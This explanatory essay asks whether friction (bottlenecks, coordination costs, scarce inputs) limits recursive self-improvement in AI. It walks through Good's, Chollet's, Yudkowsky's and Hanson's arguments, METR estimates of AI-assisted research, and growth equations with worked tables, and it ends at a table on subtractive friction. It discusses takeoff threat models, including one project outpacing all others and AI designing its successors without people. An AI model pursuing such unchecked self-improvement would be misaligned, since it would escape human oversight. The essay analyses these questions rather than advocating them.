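# Friction and the limits of recursive self-improvement in AI

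## The self-improvement loop and the claim that friction limits it

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build still better ones. If each generation speeds up work on the next, AI capability might grow at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond human level. Such a period is usually called an intelligence explosion. Sceptics have long objected that improvement also gets progressively harder: the parts of a larger system interfere with one another, more researchers need more coordination, good ideas run short, chips and data are scarce, and companies and governments react. These obstacles are together called friction. Friction could prevent an intelligence explosion, only delay one, or end it at some high level, depending on how fast friction grows compared with the gains.

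The term "recursive self-improvement" has caused considerable confusion. According to a note by two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, everyone agrees that it refers to feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. Some writers apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, or for a process that runs without people. In the broad sense, the process has been under way for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, notes in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. The philosopher Toby Ord also uses the term broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and includes cases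 where the gains quickly die out. The broad sense is more useful for judging friction because it implies nothing about speed, so evidence that AI helps to build AI is not yet evidence of an explosion.

By late 2026, AI was doing a good deal of AI research but not directing it. In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 percent in March, though people were still central to the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

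### Good's argument and its missing premise

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

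The argument for an explosion relies on repetition, which, as Ord points out, Good left implicit. The first machine must design a second that is better at design, the second must then produce a third, and so on.

Repetition alone does not establish the conclusion either. Suppose a machine with capability 1 (in any unit) designs a successor with capability 1.1, which designs one at 1.15, which designs one at 1.175, so that the gain halves each time. Every machine is better than its designer and the series never ends, yet no machine exceeds 1.2. Everything Good said about machines designing better machines is true in this example. The conclusion also requires a premise about amounts that the example does not satisfy, namely that each round brings enough improvement to make the next round at least as productive.

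"At least as productive" is ambiguous, and much of the later dispute depends on which meaning is used. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, one of the main critics of the explosion argument, distinguishes absolute from relative growth. Absolute growth is the change in a quantity, so going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 3. Relative growth is the percentage change, so going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4. If every round brings the same absolute gain, capability grows linearly, which few people would call an explosion, while the same percentage gain every round makes it grow exponentially. For the percentage growth rate to keep rising, each round must bring a larger percentage gain than the last, or a similar gain in less time.

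Even if the premise fails, capability may still grow without limit, because, as Ord notes, some shrinking gains add up without limit. If the first round adds 0.1, the second adds half as much as the first, the third adds a third as much as the first, and so on, capability will eventually exceed any given level. But a single doubling from the starting level of 1 would take more than 12,000 rounds. The important question is therefore how quickly the gains shrink, and over what range of capability.

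### Returns, friction and the environment

Returns are the extra improvement that a more capable system produces in the next round. They are high if doubling a system's capability lets it find twice as many useful changes to its own training method in a month, and low if it finds only a few more.

Friction is any cost or delay in further improvement that grows as the system becomes more capable. A training run that always takes three months, however capable the model, is not friction because it delays every round equally. It can still be a bottleneck, which is an input or step that limits overall progress however much everything else improves. Once the rest of the work takes only a week, the training run takes up nearly the entire round.

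The environment is everything outside the part being improved, including other components, people, hardware, data, institutions and the physical world. What counts as the environment therefore depends on which part is being improved. Ord considers an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work and gives it tools. Here the model is part of the environment because the agent does not change it. Ord expects some improvement from such a loop but thinks it very unlikely to take off towards infinity, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A very short loop can therefore run out of gains quickly if everything around it stays the same.

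In these terms, the sceptical claim, best known from a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, is that friction rises with capability and that it rises faster than returns. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion could accept the first part, which establishes little on its own. Suppose a system's work would raise its capability by 10 percent each round, and friction takes back an amount equal to 4 percent of its capability. When the system is a hundred times more capable, friction is a hundred times larger in absolute terms, but capability still grows by 6 percent a round. The sceptical claim therefore depends almost entirely on the second part, which is about relative rates and cannot be settled by listing obstacles.

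### Four shapes of growth

The table follows four invented systems. Capability is in multiples of the starting level, and every system gains 10 percent in its first round.

| Growth | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 40 | Round 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 0.1 each round | 1 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Exponential: adds 10% each round | 1 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 45 | 304 |
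| Super-exponential: adds 10%, then 11%, then 12%, and so on | 1 | 1.10 | 1.37 | 3.9 | 34 | 26,400 | about 300 million |
| S-shaped: levels off at 20 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 15 | 19 |

Exponential growth may be too slow for advocates of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. Most authors have therefore assumed faster growth. A common choice is hyperbolic growth, which in the equations reaches infinity at a finite date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

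Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes growth will actually become infinite. The usual view is that the equations describe part of the path and fail before the end. Ord also shows that super-exponential growth doesn't have to reach infinity at a finite date. In the third row of the table, for example, the percentage growth rate rises in every round, but growth never becomes infinite.

By round 3, the highest and lowest figures in the table differ by about 5 percent, and the exponential and S-shaped systems are still nearly equal at round 10. Such curves generally start out close together. Ten percent of 1 is 0.1 and ten percent of 1.1 is 0.11, so constant and compounding gains hardly differ until many have accumulated. The S-shaped system can be thought of as exponential growth minus a drag term, which removes a share of the growth equal to the share of the ceiling already reached.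 With a ceiling of 20, the drag removes a twentieth of the growth at capability 1, half at 10, and all of it at 20. An observer at the start would need very precise measurements to notice the drag and could not directly see how high the ceiling is.

We lack precise measurements of AI capability, and the shape of the growth curve depends on the unit chosen. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength that tracks the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. There is no agreement on which shape is right for general intelligence. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation. He still counts them as some evidence, which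 seems right, since a rising growth rate should make an explosion slightly more credible.

Thorstad draws a more sceptical lesson from world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growing exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the century. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated this growth to an infinite population in 2026. Current projections have population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. He argues that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion must show that growth will stay fast while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude, and that fast early growth is not enough to show this.

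The example of human population is a good argument against careless extrapolation, but a weaker guide to where AI would level off. That level depends on what limits growth, and the causes that limit human population have no obvious counterpart in software. Ord accepts that growth will probably slow, but points out that if it slows only after capability has risen many orders of magnitude, a model of explosive growth could still be right about nearly the whole range of capability that matters.

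### Stopping, slowing and levelling off

"Friction limits self-improvement" can mean that improvement stops, that it slows, or that it continues up to a ceiling. People often switch between these meanings without saying so, and an argument that supports one may not support the others.

If improvement stops, the loop ends near where it began, as with the machines that never get past 1.2. Ord allows that the ascent might stall early because of limitations inherent in the AI system that starts it. That would rule out an intelligence explosion, at least from that starting point.

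If improvement merely slows, every level of capability can still be reached, but each takes longer. Suppose progress slows in inverse proportion to capability, so that a system ten times as capable advances at a tenth of the speed. In Ord's table of growth rates, capability then grows as the square root of time, so reaching ten times a given level takes about a hundred times as long. This is not an explosion, but progress slowed by friction can still be fast compared with human-only research. If friction cuts a thirtyfold acceleration of AI research to a tenfold one, the world still gets a decade of human-only progress every year. Ord uses the tenfold case to argue that self-improvement could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve does not change.

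A ceiling is a different kind of limit, because growth can accelerate for most of the way towards it. Ord lists several possible ceilings, some much higher than others. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits of computation, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of a given amount of computing power. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. None of these limits implies that the ceiling is near human level. Strictly speaking, improvement that stops early has also reached a ceiling, though a low one, so these two readings disagree about how high the ceiling is.

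The effects can also come one after another. Ord finds it quite plausible that AI capability will first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then super-exponentially as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycle time (the time one round of improvement takes). But he thinks cycle time is very unlikely to shrink to zero. Once it reaches its minimum, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, and later slows as capability approaches a ceiling. In this scenario, friction limits first the speed of growth and then the level of capability, but an intelligence explosion still happens.

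These differences matter to the debate about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The debate is about how fast takeoff would be and whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest. Thorstad reports that Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it happens within minutes, hours or days and moderate if it takes months or years, and that Bostrom thinks it highly likely to be one or the other. Speed affects how far ahead a project gets because a lead of a few months is a small gap in capability when progress is slow and a very large one when it is fast. Strong friction would therefore tend to give competitors and governments more time.

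The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad considers sustained explosive growth an extraordinary claim, and thinks confidence in it should stay low until its advocates produce many excellent reasons for it. The METR researchers, who are concerned with forecasting risk, find no overwhelming evidence for any of the ways they consider that an acceleration might fizzle out, such as shortages of data, computing power or experiments. They conclude that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The two positions are compatible, since something can be improbable without being ruled out. Evidence about how quickly particular kinds of friction grow could shift either position.

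## Chollet's argument that the surroundings slow every self-improving system

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, published an essay in 2017 that has circulated under two titles, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". The second is a much weaker claim, and his argument supports it better.

In December of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a long-standing advocate of the explosion hypothesis, answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's target was the idea that a "seed AI", slightly better than people at solving problems in general, would design better AIs and soon leave human intelligence orders of magnitude behind. Yudkowsky accepts this as more or less what he meant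 when he coined the term in 1998. Chollet gives many examples, but the argument behind them has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence depends on its situation. A mind solves problems only with a suitable body, upbringing and culture, and only problems of the kind it has adapted to.
2. No part of a system improves alone. Most human problem-solving ability lies in books, computers, institutions and other people, so a better brain improves one part of a much larger system.
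3. When one part improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.
4. Improvement provokes opposing processes, which counteract it.
5. Self-improving systems therefore progress linearly or along an S-curve.
6. Conclusion: AI that helps to build AI is one more self-improving system, so it will not cause an intelligence explosion.

Chollet accepts that AI can help to build AI. He thinks recursive self-improvement is everywhere, and his examples include manufacturing robots that make better manufacturing robots, empires that gain more means of conquest as they grow, and money that earns more money. In his view, civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving ability for a very long time, and better artificial brains would join this process without changing its character. He expects linear or S-shaped progress because he thinks bottlenecks and opposition build up, and because he thinks existing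 loops already behave this way. If he were right about existing loops, their behaviour would be evidence against an explosion even if his theory about bottlenecks and opposition were wrong.

He restated the argument in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, part of which appears in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. "Exponential progress triggers exponential friction," he said. He described a device that measures its own acceleration and has an engine that accelerates it further in proportion. In air, drag would limit the device to a top speed. Without air, it would reach some other limit, perhaps the speed of light. Chollet thought science was a good model for self-improving AI because, by his reading, science consumes exponentially more resources but produces only linear progress. But he called this an intuition and said he wasn't trying to prove anything.

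Chollet's conclusion requires friction to grow faster than returns. Exponential growth in friction isn't enough, because capability can keep growing exponentially alongside it. Each of his premises therefore has to show more than the existence of a source of friction.

### How general intelligence can be

Chollet offers several kinds of evidence that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in the body of an octopus might never learn to control eight limbs. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, cannot acquire language later. People with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over their circumstances. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving algorithm outperforms chance across all possible problems. Chollet concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

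The theorem is a poor basis for this conclusion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that it is a trivial statement about random instances of a problem. Most of the problems the theorem averages over have no pattern for an algorithm to learn, whereas the real world is full of patterns.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with coin flips. Suppose a coin may be biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely beforehand. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). This is one half before any flips, five sixths after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A program that always predicts heads with probability 73 percent is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips,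 and it also learns to predict a coin that comes up heads 7 percent of the time.

Laplace's rule also misses some patterns. If the flips repeat the sequence heads, tails, tails, the rule ends up giving heads a one-third chance on every flip, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each flip with near certainty. An idealised method called Solomonoff induction, which favours the shortest computer programs that could have produced the data, would learn any pattern a short program can generate, though no real computer could carry it out. None of these methods would beat guessing if every sequence of flips were equally likely. In a world with regularities, however, they can be roughly ranked from narrow to general, and the theorem does not imply that people are the most general.

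Chollet's examples from biology also prove less than he wants. Human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that could develop without them. As Yudkowsky points out, we can't infer from this how much of human intelligence is stored in the surroundings, or whether an engineer could design a mind that depends less on its surroundings.

Yudkowsky does agree that any learner needs some experience to get from broad assumptions to skill at a particular problem, but he disputes that it needs so much that everything slows down. If an AI system needed three days to learn to use an octopus body, it would still depend on experience, but the delay would hardly matter. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

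Go is an unusually favourable case, though. The rules are complete and a computer can generate as many games as it likes, so the program's whole environment fits inside the machine. An AI system has to run the training to find out whether a new training method works, and it has to wait for a trial to find out whether a drug works. AlphaGo Zero shows that dependence on experience can slow a system very little, but how much it slows AI research is a separate question, and neither man offers data on it.

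The argument from exceptional people is weaker. Aaronson answered the claim that the cleverest people achieve nothing out of the ordinary by listing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky adds that even these men didn't have brains a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so we can learn little from their careers about what such a brain could do. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why some individuals changed history. But he also thinks that simulating a population of average people, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate scientific discovery. This seems right, so the case for fast progress doesn't depend on a single genius machine.

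### Whether brains are the bottleneck

Chollet's premise that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck is plausible as a general tendency. But it implies slow AI progress only if the other parts already limit progress or will very soon. Chollet claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI and that the environment limits us now.

Yudkowsky finds this startling and replies by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new experiments in physics or biology. He would expect progress to speed up by perhaps a factor of 50, because the researchers would lose much of the thousandfold gain waiting for their programs. If computer processors were a thousand times faster instead, he guesses that progress would speed up by at most a factor of 5.

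Neither figure is a measurement. Suppose research consists of thinking and of waiting for computers, one after the other, and only the thinking becomes a thousand times faster. Research as a whole becomes about fifty times faster only if thinking takes up roughly 98 percent of the time today. If thinking takes up half the time, research goes about twice as fast. If it takes up a tenth, research goes only 11 percent faster, and Chollet is close to right. The disagreement is therefore about the share of research time spent thinking, which researchers could in principle measure, and Chollet's essay contains no estimate of it. The calculation leaves out Yudkowsky's expectation that the faster researchers would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, which would reduce the waiting.

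According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), METR found that by October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributes 80 percent of this acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence for the estimate. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* point out that the company's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. If the attribution is roughly correct, human work was a significant bottleneck, since otherwise AI assistance with that work would have made little difference. But a doubling is far short of an explosion, and Chollet told Fridman in 2019 that one can "absolutely accelerate any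 problem-solving process".

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky argues that capable agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when wheat ran short in the Middle Ages. Every necessary input has either kept pace with the economy or been replaced. This is a good answer to Chollet's use of "inevitably" about bottlenecks, but a weaker one to the claim that bottlenecks slow things down, because finding a substitute takes time and effort. An economy can work around a bottleneck and still grow slowly if replacing the scarce input takes decades.

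Yudkowsky also asks why an agent clever enough to design its own biology and molecular machinery would still depend on the rest of the human economy. Perhaps it wouldn't, but such an agent would already be far beyond human level, and Chollet's question is whether the self-improvement loop would get that far. The system would have to get past earlier shortages while it still depended on human suppliers.

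The premise about opposing processes has a similar gap. Chollet expects them to "squash" self-improvement, while Yudkowsky replies that the economy has grown exponentially despite whatever opposition it met. It is easy to accept that some opposition will arise, but it would cancel the gains only if it grew at least as fast as they do, and Chollet gives no reason why it should.

### Linear science and exponential economies

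The part of Chollet's argument most open to challenge is his claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice. He writes that no complex real-world system follows the equation *X*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *X*(*t*), with *a* greater than 1, which describes growth by the same factor in every period.

Yudkowsky answers that world output refutes this. The world economy is complex and contains the kind of feedback Chollet has in mind, yet its output has grown roughly exponentially in recent history. Chollet's own example of personal investing also counts against him, since compound interest is the textbook case of exponential growth. No investor's fortune compounds forever, but that doesn't show that exponential growth never happens.

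Chollet's premise is therefore false as a statement about all self-improving systems. But Yudkowsky's counterexample, world output, doesn't show that AI would grow explosively, because exponential growth at an economy's usual pace takes centuries to reach a thousandfold increase. Explosive growth requires a high growth rate, a rising one, or both, and world output has neither on the timescale Yudkowsky has in mind.

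Chollet's strongest observation is that scientific progress in recent decades has been about linear. Yudkowsky broadly agrees, but he blames human bureaucracies and wouldn't expect a single unified agent to have the same problem. Barak instead thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists use its products, such as computer simulations, to do more science.

Part of this dispute may be about units. Suppose scientists make equally important discoveries at a steady rate, and each discovery raises what the economy can produce by 1 percent. The number of discoveries then grows linearly while output grows exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 after a hundred discoveries. Chollet's flat line for science and Yudkowsky's rising curve for the economy could therefore describe the same history. The relevant quantity for self-improving AI is its ability to carry out the next round of improvement,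 which neither the importance of discoveries nor economic output measures directly.

Chollet made another remark to Fridman that weakens the analogy. He suggested that the scientific community adjusts its use of resources to keep progress linear, because that is what it expects. When investment falls and progress slows, easier discoveries become available and somebody makes them. If so, the steady pace of science results partly from decisions about how much to invest. An AI company that suddenly had a hundred times as much research labour would have no obvious reason to keep to the old pace.

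### Bounded and still enormous

Yudkowsky repeatedly asks why Chollet's premises wouldn't also have ruled out human beings. A chimpanzee also depends on its body, its surroundings and other chimpanzees. Chollet argues that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, but this was presumably true of our ancestors' brains as well. Yet people have walked on the Moon, while even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. An argument that would also have implied that nothing could be much more capable than a chimpanzee must have something wrong with it.

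This is a good test, and Chollet's premises fail it if he means them to show that the ceiling is near human level. Intelligence can depend on its situation and still be far greater in one species than in another on the same planet.

The comparison is less useful for judging speed. Our species is around 200,000 years old, and for most of that time people had brains much like ours but nothing resembling modern technology. They lacked the accumulated knowledge and tools that Chollet emphasises. He exaggerates when he says that a clever person raised in the jungle would be no more than "a hairless ape", but better brains did need a very long time to change the world. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI system would inherit the knowledge people have already accumulated, and could copy what it learns instead of starting again with each newborn. That is a real difference from early humans, but he would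 also be admitting that the starting environment matters a great deal.

Yudkowsky calls another mistake "bounded, therefore harmless", a name he takes from a page on the website Arbital about the "harmless supernova fallacy". The mistake is to assume that a process will stop at a safe level merely because it has a limit. A supernova's heat is finite, but nobody could survive one by wearing a heat-resistant suit. Self-improvement must also stop somewhere, because matter and energy are finite and nothing travels faster than light, but these limits don't show that it would stop at a safe or familiar level.

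Once the air around Chollet's device is gone, the next limit he mentions is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. He is right that the device would never become infinitely fast, but it could still become dangerously fast. Similarly, his conclusion that self-improving systems tend to follow S-curves does not rule out an intelligence explosion. An S-curve includes a stretch of fast growth before it levels off, so an explosion with a high ceiling would itself be an S-curve. Of the two patterns he names, only linear progress would rule out an explosion at every level.

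A related fallacy, "precedented, therefore harmless", concerns Chollet's claim that recursive self-improvement is already all around us. On the Arbital page, an imaginary speaker argues that supernovas are safe because thermonuclear weapons already exist and society has managed to regulate them. Yudkowsky accepts that the world is full of positive feedback loops, but notes that a nuclear explosion is one of them. Its neutrons act much faster than humans can think, so the explosion is over before anyone can respond. Knowing that a new process belongs to the same broad class as robot factories and investment funds doesn't tell us how fast it will run.

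The accusation of fallacy shows that Chollet can't infer a low ceiling from the existence of a ceiling, but it gives no reason to think the ceiling is high. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he is only judging whether Chollet's arguments are valid and isn't trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky had a related debate with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, which MIRI later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway takeoff. They disagreed mainly about where improvement would happen. Hanson expected advances to come from many firms and spread through the economy, so that no single project would pull far ahead. Yudkowsky thought one project could improve its own AI so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind.

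Chollet's essay mixes the question of where improvement happens with the question of how fast it happens. He says that civilisation as a whole, not any individual, will create superhuman AI, that no single AI will then be able to build something greater than itself, and that progress will be roughly linear. But the location and speed of improvement can vary independently. Many companies could share their methods, buy the same chips and accelerate together, or one secretive project could hold a large lead while everyone, including the leader, advances slowly. Yudkowsky remarks that even Hanson, who disagrees with him on most of these matters, would object to the idea that all systems progress at a roughly linear pace.

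The premise that most intelligence lies outside the individual brain is better evidence for Hanson's view than for linear progress. A project that relies on outside chips, data, software and expertise can't easily get far ahead of the rest of the economy, because its suppliers limit its pace and can usually sell to its rivals too. This makes a large lead less likely, but it sets no particular limit on how fast suppliers and customers can improve together.

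Yudkowsky uses chess to argue that a single agent can beat a civilisation. The computer Deep Blue defeated the best human player, even though people had worked on chess for generations. In another match, the world champion Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently, so an AI system might outperform a large community with far less than the community's total brainpower.

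These games refute the general claim that no single agent can get much further than a civilisation that tries hard, but they don't show that the winner could have managed without the civilisation. Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, and Deep Blue's makers relied on an entire computer industry. AI developers continue to rely on others in this way, since each new generation of models needs chips, electricity and data from outside. Hanson's position is therefore easier to defend when these inputs matter most, and Yudkowsky's when a project can get most of its improvement from better software on the hardware it already owns.

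### Chollet's position in 2025 and 2026

Chollet's recent statements bear mostly indirectly on the intelligence explosion, but some of his views have clearly changed. In 2017 he described superhuman AIs as something civilisation would develop over centuries. By March 2026 he expected artificial general intelligence by about 2030, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of an interview. Such a summary is weak evidence for his exact words, but the gap between centuries and a few years is too large to be explained by wording.

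According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks that merely scaling up models has run its course as a route to intelligence, and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to unfamiliar problems and develop their own solutions. His new laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build AI on concise symbolic programs and eventually remove people from the cycle of improvement, according to Summify. This is at least a change of emphasis, since he previously wrote that human brains were never much of a bottleneck. But it is consistent with the friction argument, because Chollet has always accepted that systems can improve themselves and has disputed only how fast.

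More recently, Chollet has given a different reason for expecting limits. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio", meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can apply to new situations. In his view, this efficiency has an upper bound. Increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. Towell takes him to mean that people are already close to the bound.

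This limit is internal to the mind, whereas the limits in the 2017 essay came mostly from the mind's surroundings. It is also hard to reconcile with his earlier appeal to the no free lunch theorem. If no learning method is better than another in general, there can't be a single best conversion ratio for people to be close to. Towell uses the theorem against him, arguing that human minds may be nearly optimal for the problems our ancestors faced and far from optimal for others. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among thousands of components, which scientists had failed to do for decades even with supercomputers. Towell notes that a person can store 500 variables in a notebook but still think about only a handful of them at once.

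Even if Chollet is right about the bound, it applies to only one of the ways AI could surpass people. According to Towell, Chollet treats speed, working memory and perfect recall as separate advantages, most of which people can already get from external tools. But tools such as notebooks don't make people think a thousand times faster. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could still do far more research in a year if it ran faster or in many copies. How much more would again depend on the share of research time that faster thinking can't reduce.

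Other writers now apply the friction argument more closely to current AI development. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to building their successors, but that the more computing power and agents a company applies to the problem, the more loss and repetition it will see. Ramez Naam goes further in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and estimates, from his reading of the best current data, that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He warns that he could be wrong and that better data are needed. Chollet's argument requires an estimate of this kind, which his 2017 essay didn't contain.

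## Equations for returns, friction and cycle time

To find out whether friction outpaces returns, we need an equation that relates a system's capability to the speed at which it improves. Most recent models of recursive self-improvement use the same simple one:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and *k* is the speed at the starting level of *A* = 1. The exponent *r* describes returns. If doubling a system's capability doubles the speed of improvement, *r* is 1. If it quadruples the speed, *r* is 2, and if it multiplies the speed by only about 1.4, *r* is one half. Economists usually build *r* from separate terms for duplicated work and for ideas that become harder to find. Its value depends on the unit used to measure capability.

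The table follows six systems that all start out improving at a rate of 10 percent a month.

| *r* | Shape of growth | Months to reach 10 | Months to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Square root of time | 495 | about 5 million |
| 0 | Linear | 90 | 9,990 |
| 0.5 | Square of time | 43 | 612 |
| 1 | Exponential | 23 | 69 |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic, infinite at month 20 | 13.7 | 19.4 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic, infinite at month 10 | 9.0 | 9.99 |

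When *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises, but capability still grows without bound. When *r* is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant. When *r* is above 1, the rate keeps rising and capability would become infinite at a finite date, so the equation must fail before then.

An explosion can still be slow when the exponent is above 1. With this starting rate, the solution reaches infinity after 10/(*r* − 1) months, which is 100 months for *r* = 1.1 and 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, for *r* = 1.01.

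The exponent also determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, each later one takes 75 percent as long as the one before, and the total never exceeds 8 months. In the equation above, these cases correspond to *r* of about 0.42 and 1.42.

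Improvement gets harder whether progress explodes or fizzles. It explodes when the number of papers needed for each doubling of capability grows more slowly than the number of researchers. If both numbers double each time, growth is exponential. Progress that fizzles can still be fast at first. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet capability rises about thirtyfold in just under a year.

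### Friction that divides the gains

The best-known equation with an explicit term for friction is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, including the system's own effort. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. If recalcitrance stays constant and optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially.

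The ratio predicts nothing unless we specify how its numerator and denominator change. Almost any history of progress would fit it, because one can always attribute a slow period to high recalcitrance. But it does show how progress slows when friction divides the gains.

Suppose optimisation power rises as *A*^1.5, which without friction would make capability infinite at month 20. If recalcitrance rises as *A*^0.25, *r* is the difference between the exponents, 1.25, so growth is still hyperbolic but capability becomes infinite at month 40. If recalcitrance rises as *A*^0.5, *r* is 1 and growth is exponential. If it rises as *A*², friction grows faster than returns and *r* is −0.5. Capability then takes 17 years to reach 10 and 555 years to reach 100, but it still grows without limit.

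The same is true even if friction grows exponentially with capability, which is one way to interpret Chollet's phrase "exponential friction". Capability then rises as the logarithm of time, according to the table of growth rates in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If capability starts out growing at 10 percent a month, a tenfold rise would take almost 7,000 years. This is not a mathematical ceiling, but growth that slow would be indistinguishable from one in practice.

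Friction that divides the gains slows growth but never stops it. This result follows from the form of the equation. Ord points out that diminishing returns cannot halt growth in standard economic models either, because the modellers chose power laws, and that slightly more flexible equations easily produce ceilings. The absence of a ceiling in such models is therefore poor evidence that AI has none.

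### Friction that subtracts from the gains

Division suits cases where each improvement takes more work to find, while subtraction suits cases where something cancels part of the progress, such as a change that improves one component but makes others worse. Ord writes the subtractive case as d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*) − *g*(*A*), where *f* stands for the gains and *g* for a damping term that is close to zero at the start. He suggests that damping might occur because the system is running out of room to improve as it approaches some form of perfection, or because it is straining under its own size and complexity. The second cause could stop progress long before the system is near optimal.

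If gains are again *A*^1.5 and friction subtracts *d* × *A*², where *d* is a small number, growth stops when the two are equal, at *A* = 1/*d*². The table assumes that without friction, growth would start at 10 percent a month.

| *d* | Gains lost to friction at the start | Ceiling | Percentage growth rises until | Peak growth rate compared with the start | Months to half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
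| 0.1 | 10% | 100 | 25 | 2.8 times | 23.3 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25 times | 20.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 250 times | 20.1 |

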